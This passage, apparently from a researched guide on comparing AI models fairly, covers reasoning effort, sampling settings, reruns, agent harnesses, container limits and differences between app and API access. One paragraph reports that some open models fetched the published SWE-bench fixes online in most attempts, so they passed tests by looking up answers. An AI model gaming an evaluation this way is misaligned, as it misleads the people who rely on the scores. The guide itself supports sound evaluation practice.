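B scores higher than A at all four effort levels when the models are compared by effort label, but with the same budget of 40 cents per task, A scores 58% and B scores 45%. Across the full range of budgets, A is better below 80 cents per task and B is better above it. A company with thousands of routine tasks would therefore want A, while a researcher looking for the best possible result would want B.

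If each task has a budget of 40,000 tokens instead of 40 cents, B leads by 2 points, because a token limit doesn't account for B costing twice as much per token.

Matching effort labels is the weakest of the three rules because one company's "high" need not equal another's. McFadyen and colleagues instead ran Anthropic's models at xhigh and OpenAI's at high, and gave both the same limit of 16,000 thinking tokens per response.

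Matching budgets suits a buyer who knows what a task is worth. Evaluators can't set effort to an exact dollar amount, so they have to run several effort levels, measure what each costs and estimate the score at the chosen budget from the measured points on either side. They must also decide how to divide the budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from 41.7% to 60.6% when a correct answer in any of the ten attempts counted. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

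Testing every reasoning effort level gives the most information but needs the most runs. To save money, an evaluator can start with the lowest, default and highest levels of each model. If one model scores higher at equal or lower cost throughout, testing more levels is unlikely to change the conclusion. If the models' score-versus-cost curves cross, the evaluator can spend the remaining money on levels near the crossing.

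For agents, AISI also suggests choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success at several limits. Successes are expensive when the limit is very low, because hardly any attempts succeed, and a very high limit lets the agent keep spending money on attempts that have already gone wrong. The limit with the lowest cost per success is somewhere in between and may differ from model to model.

### Temperature and top-p

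If a model gives token *i* the number *z*ᵢ, the token's probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum covers all the possible tokens. Top-p then removes unlikely ones. The software starts with the likeliest token and adds others in order until their probabilities reach a total of *p*. It discards the rest and rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

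Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with the numbers 2, 1 and 0, and top-p is 0.9.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | Tokens that top-p keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | first two |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | first two |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | all three |

At temperature 1, the first two tokens have a combined probability of 91%, so top-p removes the third and the first token's probability rises from 66.5% to 73.1%. At temperature 2, the first two have only 81%, so top-p removes nothing. A report needs to give both settings because the effect of each depends on the other.

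### How far sampling settings move scores

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found some of the largest effects. They tested nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three sets of maths problems, one with only 30 problems and another with only 40. Accuracy changed by up to 15 points when they varied the temperature from 0 to 1, and by up to 8 when they varied top-p over the same range. Higher temperatures tended to raise peak scores but make scores less stable, while higher top-p generally improved scores without making them less stable.

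Some of this movement is chance. Accuracy on the 30-problem test varied by up to 15 points over 20 runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the random choices. The paper calls this a standard deviation, but for 30 independently sampled answers a standard deviation can't exceed √(0.25 / 30), or about 9 points. The 15 points are presumably the gap between the best and worst runs, which would imply a standard deviation of about 4. Even if temperature had no effect, the highest and lowest of 11 ten-run averages, one per temperature, would then typically differ by about 4 points. A 15-point shift between temperatures is well beyond that, though it is the worst result from 27 combinations of model and benchmark.

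Newer tests, including Epoch AI's runs of gpt-oss, found smaller effects. *ReasonBENCH* tried temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 with several reasoning strategies on GPT-4.1 Nano, and average quality barely changed. None of these studies shows how the newest commercial models respond, and outsiders can't test many of those models because users can't change the temperature.

### Temperature 0 doesn't make runs identical

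*ReasonBENCH* repeated runs under controlled changes and found that scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, even though people often choose temperature 0 to get the same answer every time. Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised average scores but didn't reduce the variation, and neither did more reasoning effort.

Scores did vary less, and also rose, when *ReasonBENCH* replaced the evaluator that some strategies use with a perfect one. In these strategies, a model explores several partial solutions while the evaluator scores them and decides which to continue. The test used a number puzzle where software can check partial solutions exactly. This remedy only helps systems that use such an evaluator. Some of the remaining variation may come from how companies process requests on their computers.

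Dai and Fan found the same thing when they repeated their counting test five times on nine models without a temperature control and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at temperature 0. Sonnet's measured capacity varied more than any other model's. One model is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes results less stable, but it is enough to show that temperature 0 doesn't guarantee repeatable results.

### When a model has no temperature control

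Of the 205 models in Dai and Fan's catalogue, 33 offered no control over temperature. Twenty-seven are OpenAI models, which reject the setting. Five are Anthropic models, starting with Opus 4.7, which either reject the setting or accept it and ignore it. The last is a Google model that also ignores it. If a report lists "temperature 0" for a model that ignores the setting, the evaluator requested that value but the model ran at a different one.

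OpenAI continues this policy with its newest models. It says users must remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless the reasoning effort is `none`. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option, so their users can't set a temperature. Google still accepts a temperature setting for some models but discourages changing it. Its *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* strongly recommends keeping the default of 1.0 for Gemini 3 Pro.

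In many comparisons of leading models, evaluators cannot set every model's temperature to 0 because some models have a locked value. The closest thing to a common rule is to run each model at its developer's recommended temperature, which is the only one available for a locked model. This is also how most customers will use the model.

An evaluator can use a shared value if every model accepts the setting, but that value may suit some models better than others. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature for each model. This is reasonable for comparing best performance, provided the evaluator chooses the temperature using separate practice questions. Otherwise, if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, picking the highest average from ten runs at each of 11 temperatures would add about 2 points to a model's score even if temperature made no difference.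 For most other purposes the recommended values are better, and the evaluator can run each model once more at a shared value to check for a large effect.

### How many reruns a comparison needs

When results vary between runs, a small gap needs many reruns to detect. If *s* is the standard deviation between reruns and *d* is the true gap between two models, a common rule of thumb is

runs per model = 16 × *s*² / *d*²

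This gives an 80% chance that the gap will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Standard deviation between reruns | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 runs | 4 runs | 1 run |
| 2 points | 64 runs | 16 runs | 3 runs |
| 4 points | 256 runs | 64 runs | 11 runs |

The bottom row of the table is about right for a test with 30 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on such tests, which is enough to detect a gap of roughly 5 points but not one of 2 points. An evaluator who doesn't know the standard deviation has to estimate it first, which takes more than one run regardless of the number in the table.

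*ReasonBENCH* shows how unreliable single runs can be. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several facts, the best reasoning strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of paired runs. In a similar comparison of models, the best beat the second best in 88%. If both systems' scores vary equally and follow a normal curve, a 77% win rate means the gap between their average scores is about as large as the standard deviation of one run. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 15 runs per system, while the gap implied by an 88% win rate takes about six.

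Reruns can't remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. Running 30 questions 100 times costs about the same as running 3,000 similar questions once, so the money is better spent on more questions where they exist.

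## Choose the harness and the computing resources

Answering a multiple-choice question usually takes one request to the model, but repairing a program can take more than a hundred. The harness controls what happens between requests, so it can change the score. The score can also depend on how much memory, time and network access the model has on the computer it uses.

### What a harness does on each step

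Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define a harness as three procedures: one builds the text that the model sees, one carries out its actions, and one determines when to stop. They run in a loop:

1. The harness puts together the instructions, the descriptions of the tools and some or all of the history.
2. The model replies, usually with an action such as a command to run.
3. The harness carries out the action, collects the result and adds it to the history.
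4. The harness checks whether the run should end. If not, it returns to step 1.

Harnesses differ at every point in this loop, and some even change the task. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares the source code of coding agents, reports that some rely on the user to find the code that needs changing, while others make the model find it.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) compares records of the same model attempting the same task in different harnesses. In one task, Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image. In both harnesses, it ran a command that left the image editor waiting forever. The harness openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout, so Kimi could work out what was wrong, and it finished the task in 11 minutes. The harness PI has no default timeout, so Kimi received no further output, and the run ended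 at the 40-minute deadline with no image.

The missing timeout affects GPT-6 Astra less because Astra sets its own timeout on more than half of its commands in PI. A harness without timeouts therefore favours Astra over Kimi, even on tasks that both models could do.

A harness's safeguards can also affect models unevenly. OpenHands, another harness, ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. This happened in 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi was repeatedly sending an edit request without the text to insert. Kimi avoided this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

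### The case that harnesses matter more than models

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the choice of harness often matters more than the choice between models of similar strength. They tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, in three harnesses of their own. The minimal harness kept the whole history and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness compressed the history, offered fewer tools and retried failed calls. The full harness also checked the model's work at each step and could return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs.

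| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.1 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 1.72 |
| Improved | 58.5% | 59.0% | 56.5% | 1.17 |
| Full | 63.5% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 12.17 | 13.72 | 29.56 | |

Scores vary more across harnesses than across models. One model's scores in different harnesses typically lie about 4.3 points from their average (the square root of a mean variance of 18.48), while different models' scores in one harness typically lie about 1.5 points from their average (the square root of 2.37).

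A different model also scores highest with each harness. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine comparisons, and the two models swapped places in six of them. These reversals are weaker evidence than the variances, because three of them depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts.

### The rerun as a yardstick

Scores vary between runs even when the harness stays the same, so a difference in scores between two harnesses may not be caused by the harnesses. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared the effect of changing the harness with the effect of running the same harness again. They used three harnesses that programmers work with: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. Seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench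 Verified, and four of them also attempted 445 easier ones.

On the larger set, comparing three pairs of harnesses on each of four models gives twelve differences. For eight of them, the 90% interval lay entirely within 5 points of zero. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points when averaged over the four models, although Claude Code's system prompt and tool descriptions are about 20 times as long.

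Liu and Han also counted the tasks that passed in one run and failed in another. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of tasks whose result changed was 13% after a rerun, 13% after a change of harness, and 26% after a change of model. No harness seemed to be reliably better at particular tasks. In twelve cases, one of two harnesses passed a task and the other failed it in both rounds of testing. The same harness passed both times in five of those cases, and the other harness passed the second time in seven.

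A single run can be misleading. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Someone who had made only the second run would have reported a harness effect, but over both runs the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

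However, counting changed results can miss a harness's effect. A rerun on the 45 tasks changes about six results, usually some in each direction. If a new harness also changed six results, but all from fail to pass, the score would rise by 13 points even though the number of changes was the same. Differences in score are better evidence, but even on 445 tasks, a single run of each harness reliably detects only differences of at least about 5 points, and two leading models are often closer than that.

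Liu and Han also found two large effects in opposite directions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks.

The likely cause of Qwen's losses is a limit on the length of one response. When Qwen hit the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue. OpenCode did not, and 34 of its runs ended at the limit, 33 of them in failure. This explanation is unproven. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which could be chance, and adding Claude Code's prompt to continue made no detectable difference.

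### How both studies can be right

Zhang and colleagues chose three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so the variance across models was bound to be small. Liu and Han's models differed far more. Of the 45 hardest tasks, the weakest model solved 10 to 15 and the strongest solved 36 to 38, and changing the harness never came close to closing that gap.

Models of similar strength do change places in Liu and Han's data, though. The averages below are over two runs.

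| Harness | HY4-Preview, tasks solved of 45 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, tasks solved of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 25 | 20.5 |
| Claude Code | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| OpenCode | 22.5 | 27 |

HY4-Preview is 10 points ahead in one harness and 10 points behind in another. This pair is among the most extreme in the data, and there are only 45 tasks, so the exact sizes of the gaps are unreliable. Still, the reversal is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' argument, which they limited to comparable models.

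The harnesses also differed more in the earlier study. Zhang and colleagues built theirs to range from bare to fully equipped, while Liu and Han compared finished products. A simple harness can still do well, since mini-SWE-agent kept up with Claude Code. But Zhang and colleagues allowed only 50 steps per task, compared with Liu and Han's 300, and found that runs in the minimal harness often ran out of steps after reaching a plausible repair. Help with managing the history probably matters more when steps are scarce.

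Some of the largest published score differences come from poor adapters, the code that connects a harness to a benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which five harnesses running the same model differed by 27.4 points. One of those harnesses scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one, so the lower score mostly reflected the adapter.

Other score differences come from chance variation between single runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran an unchanged setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and its scores differed by up to 6 points. Such variation can't explain the gains of 8.5 to 13 points that Zhang and colleagues found between their minimal and full harnesses, because their two runs of each combination never differed by more than a point. That difference is surprisingly small. If 7% to 13% of results change on a rerun, as Liu and Han found, two runs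 of 100 tasks would typically differ by about 3 points. It would be useful for another team to repeat Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

Finally, an effect can depend on the tasks. OpenCode's 14-point lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shrank to less than 2 points on the larger set.

Whether the harness matters more than the model therefore depends on the comparison. Changing the harness is unlikely to reverse a 40-point lead but can easily reverse a 3-point one.

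### Other studies from 2026

Several other teams have tested the same models in more than one harness. Li and colleagues used general computer work, and Wang and colleagues used medical tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) covers command-line tasks, *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) covers whether models follow a simulated bank's rules, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) covers safety benchmarks.

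| Study | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 5 models × 4 harnesses on 3 benchmarks, plus 2 companies' own harnesses; one counted run | Claude Opus 5 is between 7.9 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra and 30.2 behind, depending on the harness |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 models × 5 harnesses × 3 runs, 107 tasks | The model explains 58% of the variance, the harness 12%, their interaction 12% and reruns 18% |
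| Huyut | 4 models × 5 harnesses, 156 cases, one run | Harness averages differ by 4.8 points, but one model's scores differ by 11.5 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 models × 3 harnesses, 50 tasks, one run | Scores of the same model differ by 0 to 8 points |
| *Safety Under Scaffolding* | 60,112 results marked safe or unsafe | The average effect of the harness is small, but its interaction with the benchmark is about three times as large |

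The percentages in the table can't be compared across studies. *Safety Under Scaffolding* divides up the variance of individual results, which is mostly unexplained because each result is either safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues divide up the variance of average scores, and averaging removes much of the random variation.

Li and colleagues found the largest reversal, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of command-line work. In the OpenHands harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In the PI harness, Claude solved 19 and Astra solved 38. With one run of each, Claude's lead in OpenHands could be chance, but Claude went from leading by 8 percentage points in OpenHands to trailing by 30 in PI, and that 38-point shift is much too large to be chance.

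In Wang and colleagues' results on questions about long patient histories, the variance across harnesses was 0.64 times the variance across models when they included all five models, but 1.45 times for the three models in their main table. The tasks and harnesses were the same, so a paper could report either factor as the more important one by choosing different models.

They also found that harnesses often differ in whether the model delivers an answer. On two of their four kinds of task, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 points, while scores on questions that every harness had answered usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Most of the difference between harnesses on these tasks therefore came from runs that ended without an answer, rather than from worse answers.

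In Huyut's study, qwen3.8-flash-next followed the rules best of the four models when a second copy of the model reviewed each action, and worst when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in the prompt. The overall test for an interaction between model and harness narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07), so this evidence is only suggestive.

Epoch AI found some of the larger differences on SWE-bench Verified, where changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It concluded that the harness has the biggest influence on the result, particularly for weaker models. The 11- and 15-point differences are the largest it found, so a typical change of harness would probably matter less.

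Harnesses also affect cost. Liu and Han, who calculated costs from list prices, found that the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models and three to four times as much with another. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness, but this widely cited figure is doubtful. By their figures, Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with one of the models. The system prompt and tool descriptions of mini-SWE-agent, the lightest harness in Liu and Han's study, take up about 800 tokens before any history. Goose's count therefore probably leaves out the text it resends every turn, and much of the 40-fold gap may be a difference in counting, as Vats and Golev note.

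### Memory, time and network access

When an agent writes and runs programs, evaluators usually provide a container for them, which is a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files and a limited share of memory and processing power. The container has a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit, and the system shuts it down if it exceeds the memory limit.

*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that Anthropic first set both numbers to the values that the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends. With those settings, even a brief rise in memory use could shut a container down, and Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard. The company then ran one Claude model in one harness at six resource levels.

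| Hard limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended value | 5.8% | Starting point |
| 3 times the recommended value | 2.1% | No significant change |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Fewer crashes don't fully explain the higher success rate, even though errors fell by 5.3 points in total and successes rose by 6. Up to three times the recommended value, errors fell by 3.7 points but the success rate hardly moved, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4.

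By then the extra resources were helping the model solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of standard data-science packages. If memory is limited, the installation crashes before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which takes much less memory. A tight limit therefore favors economical methods, while a generous one also allows heavier methods. In exam terms, the first increase in resources is an accommodation, but the second is closer to a modification.

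The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. With five times the memory, the score rose by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. Anthropic saw effects in the same direction with its other models but didn't rigorously test other companies' models. Its figures show how far one model's score can move but not how much the gap between two companies' models would change.

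Anthropic recommends setting the hard limit above the guaranteed allocation, with the gap chosen so that scores at the two values differ by no more than noise. Scores on a small benchmark are so noisy that almost any two limits would pass this check, so the evaluator should also look at whether runs are still crashing. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic suggests a limit of three times the recommended value. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on coding-agent leaderboards unless the resources are known to match.

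Time limits can also favour one harness or model, because slow responses leave an agent less time for the rest of the task. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly when busy, though Anthropic didn't measure this. Liu and Han found that Claude Code took about twice as long per step with the models they ran on their own computers, so they doubled its time limit for those models.

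Network access can invalidate a comparison if some models use it to look up answers much more often than others. SWE-bench problems come from public software projects, and the original fixes are still online. In Liu and Han's early tests, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Liu and Han discarded those scores and blocked network access to everything except the model and a local store of software packages.

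### One shared harness, several, or each company's own

Using one shared harness is the cheapest way to run a controlled comparison. Epoch AI considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually sufficient for comparing models, and warns that customising the harness for each model makes direct comparison difficult. However, the conclusion from a single shared harness applies only to that harness. If Li and colleagues had used only OpenHands for Terminal-Bench 4, Claude would have appeared better than Astra, but if they had used only one of the other three shared harnesses, Astra would have appeared better.

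Even a shared harness can change. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it significantly upgraded its harness for that benchmark in February 2026, so scores from before and after the upgrade are not directly comparable.

Several shared harnesses can show whether a lead depends on one of them, and more tasks are no substitute. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks to see how dependable their rankings are. Their measure runs from 0, where the observed differences are all error, to 1, where they are all real. Even with unlimited tasks, it can't exceed

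highest possible reliability = *M* / (*M* + *I* / *h*)

where *M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, *I* is the variance from the interaction between model and harness, and *h* is the number of harnesses. If *M* is 20 and *I* is 10, one harness gives at most 0.67 and three give at most 0.86.

Hardy and colleagues found that current benchmarks rank fixed pairs of model and harness with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, but rank the models themselves with a reliability of only 0.15 to 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. Many of these benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses, so the estimates are rough, but the formula behind them still holds.

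Evaluators comparing products can run each model in its own company's harness. Evaluators looking for each model's best setup shouldn't assume that the company's harness is the best one. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of three benchmarks, while OpenAI's Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its highest. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own general-purpose harnesses, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and found no significant difference for either model.

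Smaller models may depend more on their developer's harness. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives scores for three sizes of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex and in Terminus-2, a general harness that offers only a command line.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
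| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

The largest model leads the smallest by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 and by 2.6 in Codex. Training is one possible reason the gap differs between harnesses. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. The CAIS figures don't show whether this happened with GPT-5.4.

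In a controlled comparison of models with close scores, it is worth paying for two or three shared harnesses and at least one rerun on each. An evaluator who can afford only one harness should choose a simple one that works properly with every model and name it in the conclusion. Either way, someone should read the failed runs before trusting the scores. METR did this and found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

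A comparison should not run one model in its company's harness and the other in a shared one. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a leaderboard for questions about large programs, lists some models with both kinds of harness. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 6.3 points when both use mini-SWE-agent and by 7.5 when each uses its company's product. Mixing the two kinds of score would give a lead of either 3.0 or 10.8 points, depending on which model used its company's product.

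## Choose the access route and check what the defaults do

A model can be offered under the same name in a chat app, through the developer's API and by a dozen hosting companies. Each access route adds its own software and settings, and an evaluator can see or change only some of them.

| | Consumer app | Developer's API | Another company's hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company's own, usually hidden | Normally none unless the evaluator adds one | Normally none unless the evaluator adds one |
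| Model version | The app may switch between models | The evaluator names one | The host may run a compressed copy |
| Tools and memory | Often on | Off unless requested | Off unless requested, and sometimes faulty |
| Effort, sampling and length | The company chooses most values | The evaluator sets whatever the API accepts | The host may cap or ignore a value |

When an app switches between models, its score can be hard to interpret. *Accuracy of large language models in the Turkish dental specialization examination (DUS)* tested consumer apps on 1,027 exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 92.9% right and GPT-5 got 83.3%, but GPT-5 was in ChatGPT's Auto mode, which turns reasoning on or off for each question. The result is useful to a dentist who leaves the app on Auto, but it doesn't show how GPT-5 would have done with reasoning on for every question.

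Hosts often compress open models by storing each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but can lower accuracy. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare models, warns that some hosts may do this without saying so. A compressed copy has different weights, so strictly speaking it is a different model with the same name.

### The same questions in the app and through the API

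Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, both in the apps and through the APIs. They used nine benchmarks, ran each question five times by each route and sent the matching requests within seconds of each other. They also turned off memory and web search. (Gemini's search had no off switch, so they asked it not to search.)

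All seven systems scored lower in the app than through the API. The average gap was 3.4 points (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6), and gaps for individual systems ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Much of the average comes from an 11.9-point gap on a test of sycophancy, which measures whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story. The gap on the six general capability benchmarks averaged about 2.2 points. API scores on those benchmarks were around 95%, so the models made nearly 50% more mistakes in the apps.

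The size of the loss varied enough to change the order of some models. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but trailed it by 0.7 in the app. The rank correlation between app and API, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks. It was 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ran from 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, where they ran from about 92% to 96%. Noise alone can reorder models with such close scores, so the app probably didn't cause all of the reordering on MMLU.

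GPT-5.4 Thinking had the largest drop on a capability benchmark, from 94% to 75% on WinoGrande. The size of the drop varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why.

The researchers then tried to reproduce the apps' behaviour through the API. For five models, they added system prompts that others had published as the apps' own, but the average gap shrank by only 0.1 points. Changing the temperature and top-p made no significant difference on the two benchmarks they tried, and changing the reasoning budget mattered for only one of eight combinations of model and benchmark. The published prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Wang and colleagues also couldn't confirm that each app ran the same version of the model as the API, so part of the gap may come from differences between the models.

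*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT's app with the API for one model, GPT-5.3 Instant, and varied web search. The study used about 200 questions from each of two benchmarks, BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (safety knowledge), with three runs each.

| Benchmark | Web search | API | App | App's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
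| BBQ | Off | 81.9% | 79.1% | −2.8 |
| BBQ | On | 77.8% | 75.9% | −1.9 |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5% | 85.9% | −2.6 |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6% | 84.4% | +3.8 |

Turning on search lowered the API's SafetyBench score by 7.9 points and the app's by 1.5, which put the app ahead of the API. Comparing one model with search on to another with search off could therefore distort the results more than comparing an app to an API.

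The two studies got different results on BBQ. With search off, Encarnación and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Instant scored 2.8 points worse in the app than through the API, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Wang and colleagues found it scored 2.5 points better in the app. One team used ChatGPT without logging in, the other used business accounts, and each drew its own sample of questions. An app-to-API gap from one study is not a reliable basis for correcting scores from another.

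Different apps for the same model can also give different results. In *Large Language Models for Traumatic Dental Injuries Across Web‐Based and Mobile‐Based Interfaces*, GPT-4o wrote better answers on the web than in the mobile app, Qwen2.5-Max did better on mobile, and two other models showed no significant difference.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In early 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

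On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In its own tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users could change the setting, but most kept the default. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that some subscribers couldn't change it in Anthropic's desktop app. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

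On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume an old session. The program was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once when a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it did so at every later turn, keeping only the most recent block of reasoning. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, much like GPT-5.6 Sol in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

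On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make its output shorter. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

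For Opus 4.6, the dates work out as follows.

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Reasoning bug | Length limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 3 March | high | No | No |
| 4–25 March | medium | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | medium | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | high | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | high | No | No |
| 16–19 April | high | No | Yes |
| From 20 April | high | No | No |

Someone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with default settings could have got any of five configurations, depending on the date. The API had none of these problems, so its scores did not reflect what Claude Code's users were experiencing.

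A benchmark run inside Claude Code would probably have missed the bug too, because benchmarks seldom leave a session idle for an hour. Two unrelated changes at Anthropic also hid the bug from its staff, and code reviews and automated tests didn't catch it.

As the length limits illustrate, finding no effect on a narrow set of tests proves little. The result applies only to the kinds of task in the set, and the tests may miss a real effect even on those. Suppose a model solves 70% of 500 tasks, an evaluator runs the set once with each prompt, and the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.5. The standard error of the difference is then about 2 percentage points, and a true drop of 3 points would produce a statistically significant result only about 31% of the time.

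The 3% figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give its margin of error or say whether 3% means percentage points. If it ran many evaluations, one could have shown a drop by chance, though a drop in both models makes that less likely. The result covers only two Claude models in one harness, so it can't show whether the same line would harm GPT or Gemini models, or whether brevity is harmful in general.

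The account comes from Anthropic, whose product was at fault, and outsiders can't check most of it. According to Nolan, some users suspected the company of saving computing power on purpose, which it denies. A Microsoft researcher complained in the first half of April that Claude Code was sloppy and repeated mistakes even with effort set to max. This fits Anthropic's explanation, because the reasoning bug could have caused those problems at max effort, where the lower default didn't apply.

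An API can also malfunction. InfoQ (2025) describes three faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025, one of them on the servers behind the API. Another fault sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server during its worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes. Anyone who tested the affected models in late August could not have known about the faults.

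### One open model on many hosts

Anyone can host a model with public weights. Epoch AI tested how much the host matters by running five open models on GPQA-Diamond through various hosts, with four runs each and everything else unchanged. It also ran one of the models, GLM-4.6, on tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks that require tools. Every model's scores differed between hosts, and hosts were noticeably worse at running the new GLM-4.6 than the established Qwen3.

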